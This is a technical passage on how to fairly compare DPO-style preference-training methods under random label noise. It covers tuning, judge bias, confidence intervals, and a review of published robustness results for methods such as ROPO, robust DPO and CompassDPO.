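Testing a method at every combination of several dataset sizes and noise rates shows how fast it learns, how much noise hurts it, and whether more data would make up for the noise. Varying only the noise rate would leave out whether more data helps, and varying only the dataset size would show just how fast the method learns. The full set of combinations also tests the rule for random flips, under which a method trained on 20,000 comparisons with 20% of labels flipped should do about as well as one trained on 7,200 clean comparisons. If it does much worse, the network may be memorising flipped labels.

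Each smaller dataset should be a subset of the larger ones, and a label flipped at the 10% rate should stay flipped at 20%. Otherwise, differences between the samples will be mixed in with the effects of dataset size and label noise. Every method should train on the same files.

### Equal tuning

The gap between good and poor settings can be larger than the gain from preference training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied DPO's learning rate and β on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured quality in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two models corresponds to the probability that one beats the other. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings beat the worst by about 295 points, or an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% chance of winning,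 and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

Gorbatovski and colleagues show how tuning changes a comparison between methods. ORPO and a similar loss called ASFT originally had no β, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. On Reddit summaries, adding β and tuning it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points to 90.2% and ASFT's by 43.4 points to 87.2%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 39 points to 3.

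Using the same hyperparameter value for every method can also tune them unequally. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on grade-school mathematics with DPO and 19 alternatives. With β set to 0.1 for both methods, SimPO came last, 11.5 points below DPO. But SimPO needs a much larger β because it averages log-probabilities over tokens, while DPO sums them. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tried values of 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, and *RePO* (2025) reports that SimPO kept improving as β rose from 1 to 10. SimPO's last place may therefore reflect its settings. Li also found that SimPO came first at 7 billion parameters with the same β, so a ranking from a small pilot model may not hold for a larger one.

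The fairest rule is to give every method the same number of trials, over ranges suited to that method. *Pre-DPO* came close, with 15 trials for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which has an extra setting. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the search should continue beyond that edge. Spangher and colleagues tested three values for each of three settings for every algorithm. In all three of their experiments, DPO's best learning rate was the lowest one tested, so an even lower one might have done better.

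Extra training seeds can't replace this search. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, found that settings caused more variation than seeds across the full search, but about the same amount among the top quarter of settings.

Tuning methods equally doesn't always remove the differences between them. *PORT* (2024) tuned each method separately, and DPO still scored 58.9% on GSM8K, ahead of IPO at 56.4%, ORPO at 55.4% and KTO at 54.6%.

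Each noise rate needs its own search for the best settings, because those settings depend on the data. Mahadik and colleagues tested the same nine combinations of settings on a second preference dataset. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination on the original dataset was the worst on the new one. This evidence is indirect, because the datasets differ in more than their noise rate, but it suggests that settings chosen on clean data are a poor default for noisy data.

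The labels used for tuning should be as noisy as the training labels. A developer with unreliable annotators has no clean validation set, and using one in the comparison would make it possible to stop training just before the model starts to memorise flipped labels. For the same reason, robust DPO shouldn't receive the true flip rate, ε. It can use an estimate from a double-labelled sample, or each guess at ε can count as one of its tuning trials.

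Validation loss is a poor way to choose settings. In the Qwen3 experiments, the settings with the lowest loss were on average about halfway between the best and the worst in final quality. One reason is that β is part of the DPO loss, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. A better method is to have the noisy annotator compare each candidate's responses with the baseline's, since random label flips don't change the candidates' order on average. With nine candidates and 200 prompts, this takes 1,800 labels, which is enough to eliminate bad settings but not to separate the best few.

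Short runs can reduce the computation needed. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. This shortcut is riskier with flipped labels, because memorisation often starts late in training and an early check would miss it.

### Judges, length and distance

If the model that supplied the training labels is also the judge, it will score a policy higher for learning its own labeling mistakes. Oh and colleagues used one small, weak reward model for both labeling and judging. Judged by that model, policies often beat their starting model on more than 90% of prompts, while losing more than 10 points on general benchmarks. When a stronger reward model did both jobs, one policy's win rate was only 50–60%. It is also risky to use an AI judge from the same family as one of the models it compares. In *On Evaluating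 LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), GPT-4o ranked an earlier version of itself first.

A simulation shouldn't use the gold reward model as its only judge. However, an independent judge will disagree with some of the gold labels, so even the condition with 0% added label noise contains some wrong labels by that judge's standard. Reporting scores from both judges shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

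Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a score for a judge's mistakes. Applied to win rates, if the judge recognises a share $q_1$ of real wins and $q_0$ of real losses, the true win rate $w$ follows from the measured one $\hat w$:

$$w=\frac{\hat w+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Spangher and colleagues used a judge that was 70% accurate. If it erred equally often in both directions, a method that truly won 65% of the time would score 56%. With their 200 test prompts, the margin of error is about 7 points, so that score could easily come from a method no better than the baseline. Correcting for the judge's errors restores the 65% but widens the margin to 17 points.

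Errors like these shrink every difference without changing the order. The order can change when the judge's error rates differ between methods. Suppose method P truly wins 55% of the time and method Q 52%. The judge mislabels 10% of P's wins and 10% of its losses. Q writes longer answers, which the judge favors, so it mislabels only 5% of Q's wins but 25% of its losses. P then scores 54% and Q 61%. To correct this, people have to check a sample of each method's results separately. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 checks were enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, so five methods would need about 1,000.

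Length adjustment can also change which method ranks higher. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' test, ORPO scored 24.1% and DPO 23.4% with the adjustment, but ORPO scored 17.8% and DPO 20.0% without it. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance, but a paper that reported only one pair of scores could have named either method the winner. Reporting both pairs, along with average response lengths, prevents this.

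Developers should also compare methods at a similar distance from the reference model, because a method that moves further may gain reward only because its penalty is weaker. Using the same β doesn't ensure a similar distance, since β has a different meaning in different losses. Developers can instead measure the KL divergence on a sample of the trained policy's responses. Plotting quality against KL for all the tuning runs shows whether one method does better at the same distance. When Gorbatovski and colleagues made this plot for eight methods, the losses that compare two responses reached higher scores than those that treat each response separately, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

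A few precautions reduce the judge's inconsistency. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts a tie as half a win. Repeating some judgements is also worthwhile, since *SGDPO* (2025) reports that a GPT judge gave noticeably different scores on AlpacaEval 2 when asked twice about identical responses. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that ordinary Elo ratings, unlike win rates, depend on the order of the comparisons.

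Automatic scoring can also distort a comparison. In Li's experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, SimPO led SFT by 9.4 points on GSM8K when answers had to follow an exact format. A more lenient program that searched for the answer lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised SFT's by 3.9, which cut the lead to about 0.6.

A test that is too hard or too easy can also hide differences between methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of Li's methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of problems. A version of GRPO fell from first place on GSM8K to fourth on MATH, and SimPO rose from last to second, but the order on MATH means little when the gaps are so small. On Reddit summaries, an easy test, seven of the eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned had win rates between 90% and 93%. A pilot should confirm that the test separates a good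 model from a poor one before the main runs.

### A plan with 240 runs

Suppose expert relabelling puts a dataset's noise rate at 10%. A developer wants to compare DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO, KTO and two-stage RLHF at noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Reaching the higher rates takes random flips of 12.5%, 25% and 37.5%. With datasets of 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons and three seeds, the plan has

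$$5\times4\times4\times3=240\text{ runs.}$$

Tuning each method at each noise rate with nine settings would add 180 runs at one dataset size and 360 at two. Stopping six of the nine settings after 30% of training would cut the 360 to the equivalent of 192 full runs. It is best to tune at the smallest and largest dataset sizes, and each size in between can use the settings from whichever of those two is closer. If this takes too much compute, dropping a method is better than tuning less.

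Each seed should change the sample of comparisons, the flipped labels and the order of training. If runs with different seeds have identical scores, the code should be checked, because the seed may have had no effect. Li found that a software default had given every supervised run the same data order regardless of seed. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, and averaged 49.08% after the fix.

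With 800 test prompts, the 95% interval for the difference between two independent win rates near 50% is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{800}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{800}}\approx\pm4.9\text{ points.}$$

Testing both methods on the same prompts against the same baseline responses narrows this, because some prompts are easy or hard for every method. Let $D$ be the share of prompts on which one method beats the baseline and the other loses to it. When the two win rates are about equal, the interval becomes

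$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{D}{800}}$$

If the results were independent, $D$ would be 50% and the interval would be the same ±4.9 points. The interval narrows to ±3.8 points if $D$ is 30% and ±3.1 points if $D$ is 20%. With $D$ at 20%, narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 1,900 prompts.

These intervals describe two trained models. A claim about the methods also has to allow for variation between training runs. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested training on a model's own majority answers with three seeds. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the others. One seed had been tested on more problems, so the paper rescored it on the 175 problems used for the others, and the disagreement remained.

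Pairing scores by seed also helps. The developer subtracts one method's score from the other's for each seed and measures how much the differences vary. With three seeds, a standard deviation of 2 points in those differences gives a 95% interval of ±5 points. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO improved on SFT by an average of 0.089 across five seeds, with a paired standard deviation of 0.010, so the interval is only ±0.012. Seeds used while developing a method don't belong in this calculation. Cho and colleagues report their development seeds separately and give gains of 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points for three new seeds, an interval of roughly 1.4 to 4.7.

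Five methods make ten pairs, so comparing every pair at each of the grid's 16 combinations of size and noise rate would take 160 tests. About eight would look significant by chance even if all the methods were equal. Fitting one curve per method across the whole grid is more reliable because every run contributes to the estimate. A strict correction for multiple tests reduces false positives but can miss useful improvements. Li found that none of the 19 alternatives to DPO was significantly better, but with five seeds and the usual spread of scores, an alternative would have needed a lead of about 6 points to count as significant.

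The final report should give the win rate in every cell of the grid as well as the degradation, because a model that stays at 50% at every noise rate has no degradation but is no better than the baseline. Differences in degradation are harder to measure than differences in quality because they involve four win rates instead of two. With 800 prompts and independent results, the confidence interval for a difference in degradation is about ±7 points.

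The amount of data needed to reach a fixed score is often the most useful figure for a buyer. Suppose a method reaches a 60% win rate with 5,000 comparisons at 10% noise. At 30% noise, it reaches 58% with 10,000 comparisons and 62% with 20,000. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 14,000 comparisons for 60%, or 2.8 times as many as at 10% noise. The rule for random flips predicts four times as many, so this method needs less extra data than expected. If a method never reaches the target score within the grid, the report should list "more than 20,000" rather than extrapolate.

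## Which methods lose least in published tests

In four papers, researchers flipped the labels on a random share of training comparisons, trained several versions of DPO on the altered data and reported how far the scores fell. Each paper introduces its own method, so its results for the other methods are the fairest evidence.

### Scores before and after flipping

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, Alpaca Comparison and a dataset of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the chat models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset. Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs at five flip rates, but win rates only at 0% and 40%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used PaLM 2-XS,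 a small Google model, and about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film. All three papers date from 2024, and their models are now old.

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons labelled for safety and measured win rates with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

Each cell below gives the score with the original labels, the score at the highest flip rate and the change in points, calculated before rounding. The first row averages six combinations of model and dataset.

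| Test | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Authors' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: win rate, 40% flips | 65.3 → 55.3 (−10.0) | 59.9 → 52.6 (−7.2) | 63.4 → 59.0 (−4.4) | ROPO: 74.9 → 73.0 (−1.9) |
| Wu and colleagues: accuracy, 40% flips | 63.6 → 55.2 (−8.4) | 63.5 → 55.3 (−8.2) | 64.4 → 57.1 (−7.3) | Dr. DPO: 66.2 → 58.8 (−7.4) |
| Wu and colleagues: win rate, 40% flips | 54.4 → 49.0 (−5.4) | 51.5 → 45.7 (−5.8) | 52.2 → 53.5 (+1.4) | Dr. DPO: 56.7 → 61.7 (+5.0) |
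| *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*: win rate, 30% flips | 83.2 → 79.6 (−3.6) | 76.0 → 70.6 (−5.3) | not tested | GDPO: 85.5 → 81.1 (−4.4) |
| Liu and colleagues: win rate, 30% flips | 44.2 → 41.8 (−2.4) | 45.3 → 42.7 (−2.6) | 46.5 → 43.0 (−3.6) | CompassDPO: 59.9 → 55.1 (−4.8) |

In all five rows, the method that the cited paper proposes has the top score at the highest flip rate, but it loses the fewest points in only two.

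### High scores and small losses

Dr. DPO's accuracy is 2.6 points above DPO's with the original labels and 3.6 points above it with 40% of the labels flipped, so over 70% of the larger lead was present without any added noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead on the original labels to errors already in Anthropic's data. This is plausible, since an estimated 25–30% of those labels are wrong, but a new loss can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to noise.

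Their win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, and wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the model. Moving further from the reference model doesn't explain the rise, since Dr. DPO's KL divergence was 7.96 and DPO's was 8.32. If chance produced the rise, it could also have produced most of DPO's 5.4-point fall.

The later GAPO test by Cho and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because they probably reused the published Dr. DPO accuracies under random label flips. Their figures match the original ones after rounding at all five flip rates.

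Counting lost points favours methods that learned little. In the safety test, Pythia won 40.2% of comparisons before any preference training, and DPO with the original labels raised that to only 44.2%, so it could lose only about 4 points before returning to its starting level. The table below therefore adds the share of each method's gain that remained after 30% of the labels were flipped, and the percentage of responses that MD-Judge, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe.

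| Method | Win-rate points lost | Share of gain kept | Unsafe responses, 0% → 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.4 | 40% | 57% → 69% |
| Conservative DPO | 2.6 | 50% | 60% → 71% |
| IPO | 3.0 | 40% | 62% → 69% |
| Robust DPO | 3.6 | 44% | 58% → 66% |
| Dr. DPO | 4.5 | 74% | 17% → 32% |
| CompassDPO | 4.8 | 76% | 13% → 22% |

DPO loses the fewest points when trained on the flipped labels, but CompassDPO keeps the largest share of its gain from preference training. The share is more useful to a buyer here, because a model trained with DPO on those labels is barely better than one with no preference training.

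Dr. DPO's 13-point lead over DPO when no labels were flipped is also much larger than the 2.3-point lead Wu and colleagues found on dialogues with the same base model. Errors already in the safety labels could explain some of the difference, and so could training settings that suited DPO badly.

### What ROPO's extra passes contribute

Liang and colleagues report that flipping 20% of the preference labels lowered ROPO's score by at most 2.4 points, IPO's by at most 5.0, robust DPO's by at most 8.0, conservative DPO's by at most 12.7 and DPO's by at most 14.4.

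DPO's 14.4-point loss, measured with Llama 2 7B on Reddit summaries, partly reflects a difference in training length. With the original labels, DPO's win rate was 49.0% after one pass through the data and 53.6% after two, so the reported 56.8% must come from the third pass. With 20% of the labels flipped, the reported 42.4% came from the first pass, and the win rate had fallen to 39.2% by the third. After one pass in both conditions, the loss was 6.6 points.

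The 14.4-point loss comes from choosing the best stopping point at each noise rate, which is reasonable. It combines the damage from flipped labels in the first pass with the gains that DPO could no longer make in later passes. A developer who planned to train for only one pass would expect the smaller loss.

On the same task, ROPO's win rate after one pass was 74.0% with the original labels and 58.4% with 20% of labels flipped, a loss of 15.6 points, more than twice DPO's. After three passes, the win rates were 78.8% and 78.0%. ROPO's stability on this task therefore depends on repeated cycles of training and filtering. Its loss function gave little protection in the first pass, a weakness it shares with other losses that give less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking.

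Liang and colleagues also added ROPO's parts one at a time, using Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback.

| Version | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Lost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 7.9 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 2.9 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 1.4 |
| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 3.4 |

In these figures, the loss function raised the score at 40% flips by 3.7 points and filtering added only 1.7, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part. Generating new responses raised the score with the original labels but slightly lowered it at 40% flips, so the full method lost more than the version without this step. DPO's 90.6 is the published score of an existing model, Zephyr 7B, not a new run, so its 7.9-point loss may partly come from differences in training.

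The new responses give ROPO data that the other methods didn't receive, which may explain part of its 16- to 22-point lead on Reddit summaries with the original labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, an independent test, supports this explanation. It compared ROPO's loss with DPO on six datasets without added flips, and their win rates against PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, never differed by more than 1.3 points. ROPO's loss therefore seems to have no general advantage on ordinary labels.

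### Robust and conservative DPO in other groups' tests

Robust DPO has the best record in independent tests. In the ROPO experiments, it scored below DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset with the original labels. It scored higher than DPO in three of the six with 20% of labels flipped, and in all six with 40% flipped. Some of the gaps were only half a point, but if the combinations were independent, it would come out ahead in all six by chance one time in 64.

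The win rates in the Dr. DPO paper show the same reversal. Robust DPO trailed DPO by 2.2 points with the original labels but led it by 4.5 points with 40% of the labels flipped. In the safety test, Robust DPO led at every flip rate, by about 1 to 2 points.

The theory predicts this crossover, because the correction makes training noisier at every flip rate but helps more as the flip rate rises. The advantage at high rates applies only to random flips. When Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of labels according to a pattern, robust DPO did worse than plain DPO.

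Conservative DPO has a weaker record. In the ROPO experiments, flipping 40% of the labels lowered its score by 17.4 points with Mistral on UltraFeedback but did not lower it with Llama on the same data. On average, its score fell less than DPO's, but it started lower and was 2.7 points below DPO's at 40% flips. In the Dr. DPO paper, its accuracy was almost identical to DPO's at every flip rate reported for both.

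The test on everyday plans doesn't reliably show whether DPO or conservative DPO loses less from flipped labels. With one run per setting and 861 test tasks, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. Between 10% and 30% flips, conservative DPO's win rate fell by 2.8 points, from 73.4% to 70.6%, while DPO's fell by 3.5, from 83.0% to 79.6%. But conservative DPO lost more over the full range from 0% to 30%, because the first 10% of flips lowered its win rate by 2.6 points and DPO's by only 0.1. DPO's lead of about 9 points at 30% flips is much more reliable.

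### Limiting the influence of single pairs

CompassDPO is designed to stop a few pairs from dominating each training step. Liu and colleagues found that, over three passes of ordinary DPO, the gradient within batches became increasingly concentrated on a small share of the pairs, while accuracy on validation pairs levelled off or fell.

Their method has two parts. Directional control begins after the first 30% of training steps. It looks for pairs whose label the policy contradicts most strongly and mixes in the loss for the reversed label. With $h$ as the scaled margin and $w$ as the mixing weight, a pair's gradient weight becomes

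$$\sigma(-h)-w$$

This is conservative DPO with a different $\varepsilon$, called $w$, for each pair. Most pairs have a $w$ of zero, and the average $w$ over a batch can't exceed 0.3. A pair with $h=-3$ has a weight of 0.95 under DPO, and a $w$ of 0.5 lowers it to 0.45. A $w$ of 1 is the same as flipping the label.

Magnitude control then takes the pairs whose loss is in the top 30% of the batch and lowers each loss part of the way to the threshold. It treats wrongly labeled pairs and correctly labeled hard pairs the same way, keeping some of the gradient from both.

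When Liu and colleagues tested each part of CompassDPO alone on the original labels, both parts improved on DPO, and magnitude control helped more. Much of CompassDPO's advantage may therefore come from steadier training in general. Without added flips, its win rate was also 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than Dr. DPO's on all four base models.

The flip test used only Pythia, the smallest of the four models and the one on which the older methods differed least from DPO. With the original labels, robust DPO beat DPO by 2.3 points on Pythia but by 6.9 to 12.9 points on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The methods could therefore rank differently under flipped labels on a stronger model.

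Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, introduced DPO-COV, which limits single pairs in another way. It assumes that something may have shifted each pair's score gap, estimates the size of that shift and charges a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit for it. Solving for the best shift shows that this has a simple effect on training. The weight of a pair becomes

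$$\min\big(\sigma(-g),\,\lambda\big)$$

where $g$ is the scaled margin plus a small adjustment for response length. A pair therefore has its usual DPO weight until it reaches a ceiling of $\lambda$. If we ignore the length adjustment and set $\lambda$ to 0.1, a flipped pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.10 and a correct pair with a margin of 3 has 0.05. The flipped pair pulls about twice as hard as the correct one, instead of 20 times. With a fifth of labels flipped and all careful annotators in agreement, the margin would settle at about 3.7 instead of 1.39.

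DPO-COV also penalises long responses and adds a small SFT term that raises the probability of the response labelled as better. If the label is flipped, this term raises the probability of the worse response.

Chen and colleagues proved that, if the reward model can represent the true reward and the data cover good responses well enough, the method's loss of quality is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Xi+\log K}{n}}$$

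where $\Xi$ is the total size of the shifts over all $n$ comparisons and $K$ measures how many different reward functions the model can represent. The bound shrinks with more data if the total corruption grows slowly. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, $\Xi$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound stops shrinking. The guarantee is thus useful for a handful of bad labels in a large dataset, but not for 20% random flips.

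Their main experiment flipped no labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on Argilla's mix of about 7,000 comparisons and measured its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| DPO with the ceiling only | 7.04% |
| DPO with the length penalty only | 7.30% |
| DPO-COV | 7.61% |

DPO-COV beat the length penalty alone by 0.3 points. This measure comes from AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts. An ordinary win rate near 7% on that many prompts has a margin of error of almost 2 points. DPO-COV also had three settings to tune on held-out data, while DPO had none because β was fixed at 0.05 for every version. The experiment gives little reason to prefer DPO-COV, and it does not measure how well the method tolerates flipped labels.

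### Why DPO looks fragile in some tests

With 20% of labels flipped, DPO's reported drop ranges from 1.1 points in the safety test to 14.4 on Reddit summaries. With 30% flipped, it kept 90% of its improvement over the SFT model in the test on plans, but only 40% of its improvement over the untrained model in the safety test. The papers differ in how they measure quality, how noisy the labels were before any were flipped, how easy the pairs are to learn from and how they tuned each method.

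The result for the same models can depend on the measure used. In the safety test, flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by 2.4 points, but raised its share of unsafe responses by 12 points according to MD-Judge and by 6 points according to Nemotron Safety Guard, another classifier. The win rate would therefore mislead a developer who cares mainly about unsafe answers.

Accuracy on held-out pairs can understate the loss, because the test labels may be wrong too. If 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data are wrong at random, DPO's measured fall from 63.6% to 55.2% means that its true accuracy fell from 77% to 60%, twice the reported loss.

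Errors already in the training labels also matter. If 25% of labels are wrong at the start, flipping 40% of all labels raises the noise rate to 45%, where Gao and colleagues found that quality falls steeply. In the test on plans, PaLM 2-L both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the data contained no errors by the judge's standard before the flips. Flipping 30% of those labels therefore gave a noise rate of 30%, where quality still falls fairly slowly.

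Those plans may also have been unusually easy to learn from. Each pair contained one plan written by a person and one by PaLM 2-L. DPO identified the preferred plan in 94% of these pairs, but in only 62% of pairs with plans from PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, and 66% with plans from PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. The model seems to have learned largely to tell human-written plans from PaLM 2-L's. When tens of thousands of labels all bear on one simple distinction, the correct labels easily outweigh the flipped ones.

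With 40% of the labels flipped in the ROPO experiments, DPO lost 13 and 22 points on Reddit summaries, compared with 4 to 8 points on the two chat datasets. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is more sensitive to noise because it is a more objective task. Another possible explanation is that the original summary labels already contained errors. If about 20% of them were wrong, flipping 40% would raise the noise rate to 44%.

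A poorly tuned β can also lower win rates in a way that looks like damage from wrong labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* includes a condition that flips no labels but replaces each soft label with its average over possible flips, so that at a 30% flip rate a 90% preference becomes 66%. For GDPO, the only effect is to multiply β by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.12. GDPO's win rate still fell from 85.5% to 81.8%, almost as far as the 81.1% it reached with real flips. Raising β to 0.75 would have restored the original loss function. Retuning β at each noise rate may therefore remove some of the degradation seen in tests with fixed settings.

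### RLHF, KTO, SFT and best-of-n

All the methods in these flip tests are variants of DPO. Liu and colleagues included an SFT baseline, but only with unflipped data. Its win rate was 41.1% on Pythia, slightly above the untrained model. On Qwen2.5 7B it was 25.1%, compared with 69.1% for the untrained model, so SFT can do badly even without wrong labels. These results don't show whether DPO loses more than two-stage RLHF, KTO or SFT when all learn from the same flipped comparisons.

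Combining scores from separate papers would not reliably fill this gap, because DPO's loss at a single flip rate varies by 13 points between tests, more than most plausible differences between families of methods. If RLHF lost 5 points on one dataset and DPO lost 10 on another, that would not show that RLHF tolerates noise better.

When SFT trains on the preferred responses, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons replaces the same share of its demonstrations with rejected responses. As a rough estimate, suppose that the model reproduces its data exactly, and that preferred responses win 60% of comparisons with some baseline while rejected ones win 40%. With 20% flips, SFT's win rate would fall from 60% to 56%. This loss grows linearly with the noise rate, whereas DPO's tends to be small at first and then steep. SFT could therefore lose more than DPO at low noise rates and less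 at high ones, though the quality of the preferred responses would also limit its performance.

There is some indirect evidence that KTO tolerates wrong labels. Its loss function has the same shape as the bounded term in ROPO's. When 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback were flipped, ROPO's loss function alone reduced the performance drop from 7.9 points to 2.9. But ROPO learns from comparisons and KTO from single ratings, so the result may not carry over. ROPO's performance also dropped sharply after one pass on Reddit summaries, so a bounded loss function may need several passes before it helps.

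The accuracy figures in the Dr. DPO paper are the closest available evidence for two-stage RLHF, because they measure how well a DPO policy works as a reward model. They don't cover over-optimisation during reinforcement learning or explicit reward models, which Shi and colleagues found more accurate when unflipped labels were scarce.

Best-of-n selection uses the same reward model without reinforcement learning. The starting model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them and the user sees the one with the highest score. This limits how much harm a mistaken score can do, because a response can win only if it is among the $n$ candidates:

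$$P(\text{the user sees } y)\le n\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In the earlier example, reinforcement learning could turn an overrated kind of answer that appears once in 10,000 responses into 69% of the output. Best-of-16 could raise it to at most 0.16%. It doesn't protect against mistakes about common kinds of answer, because these will often be among the 16 candidates. The developer also has to generate 16 responses for every request, and the method can't produce a good answer that the starting model almost never writes.
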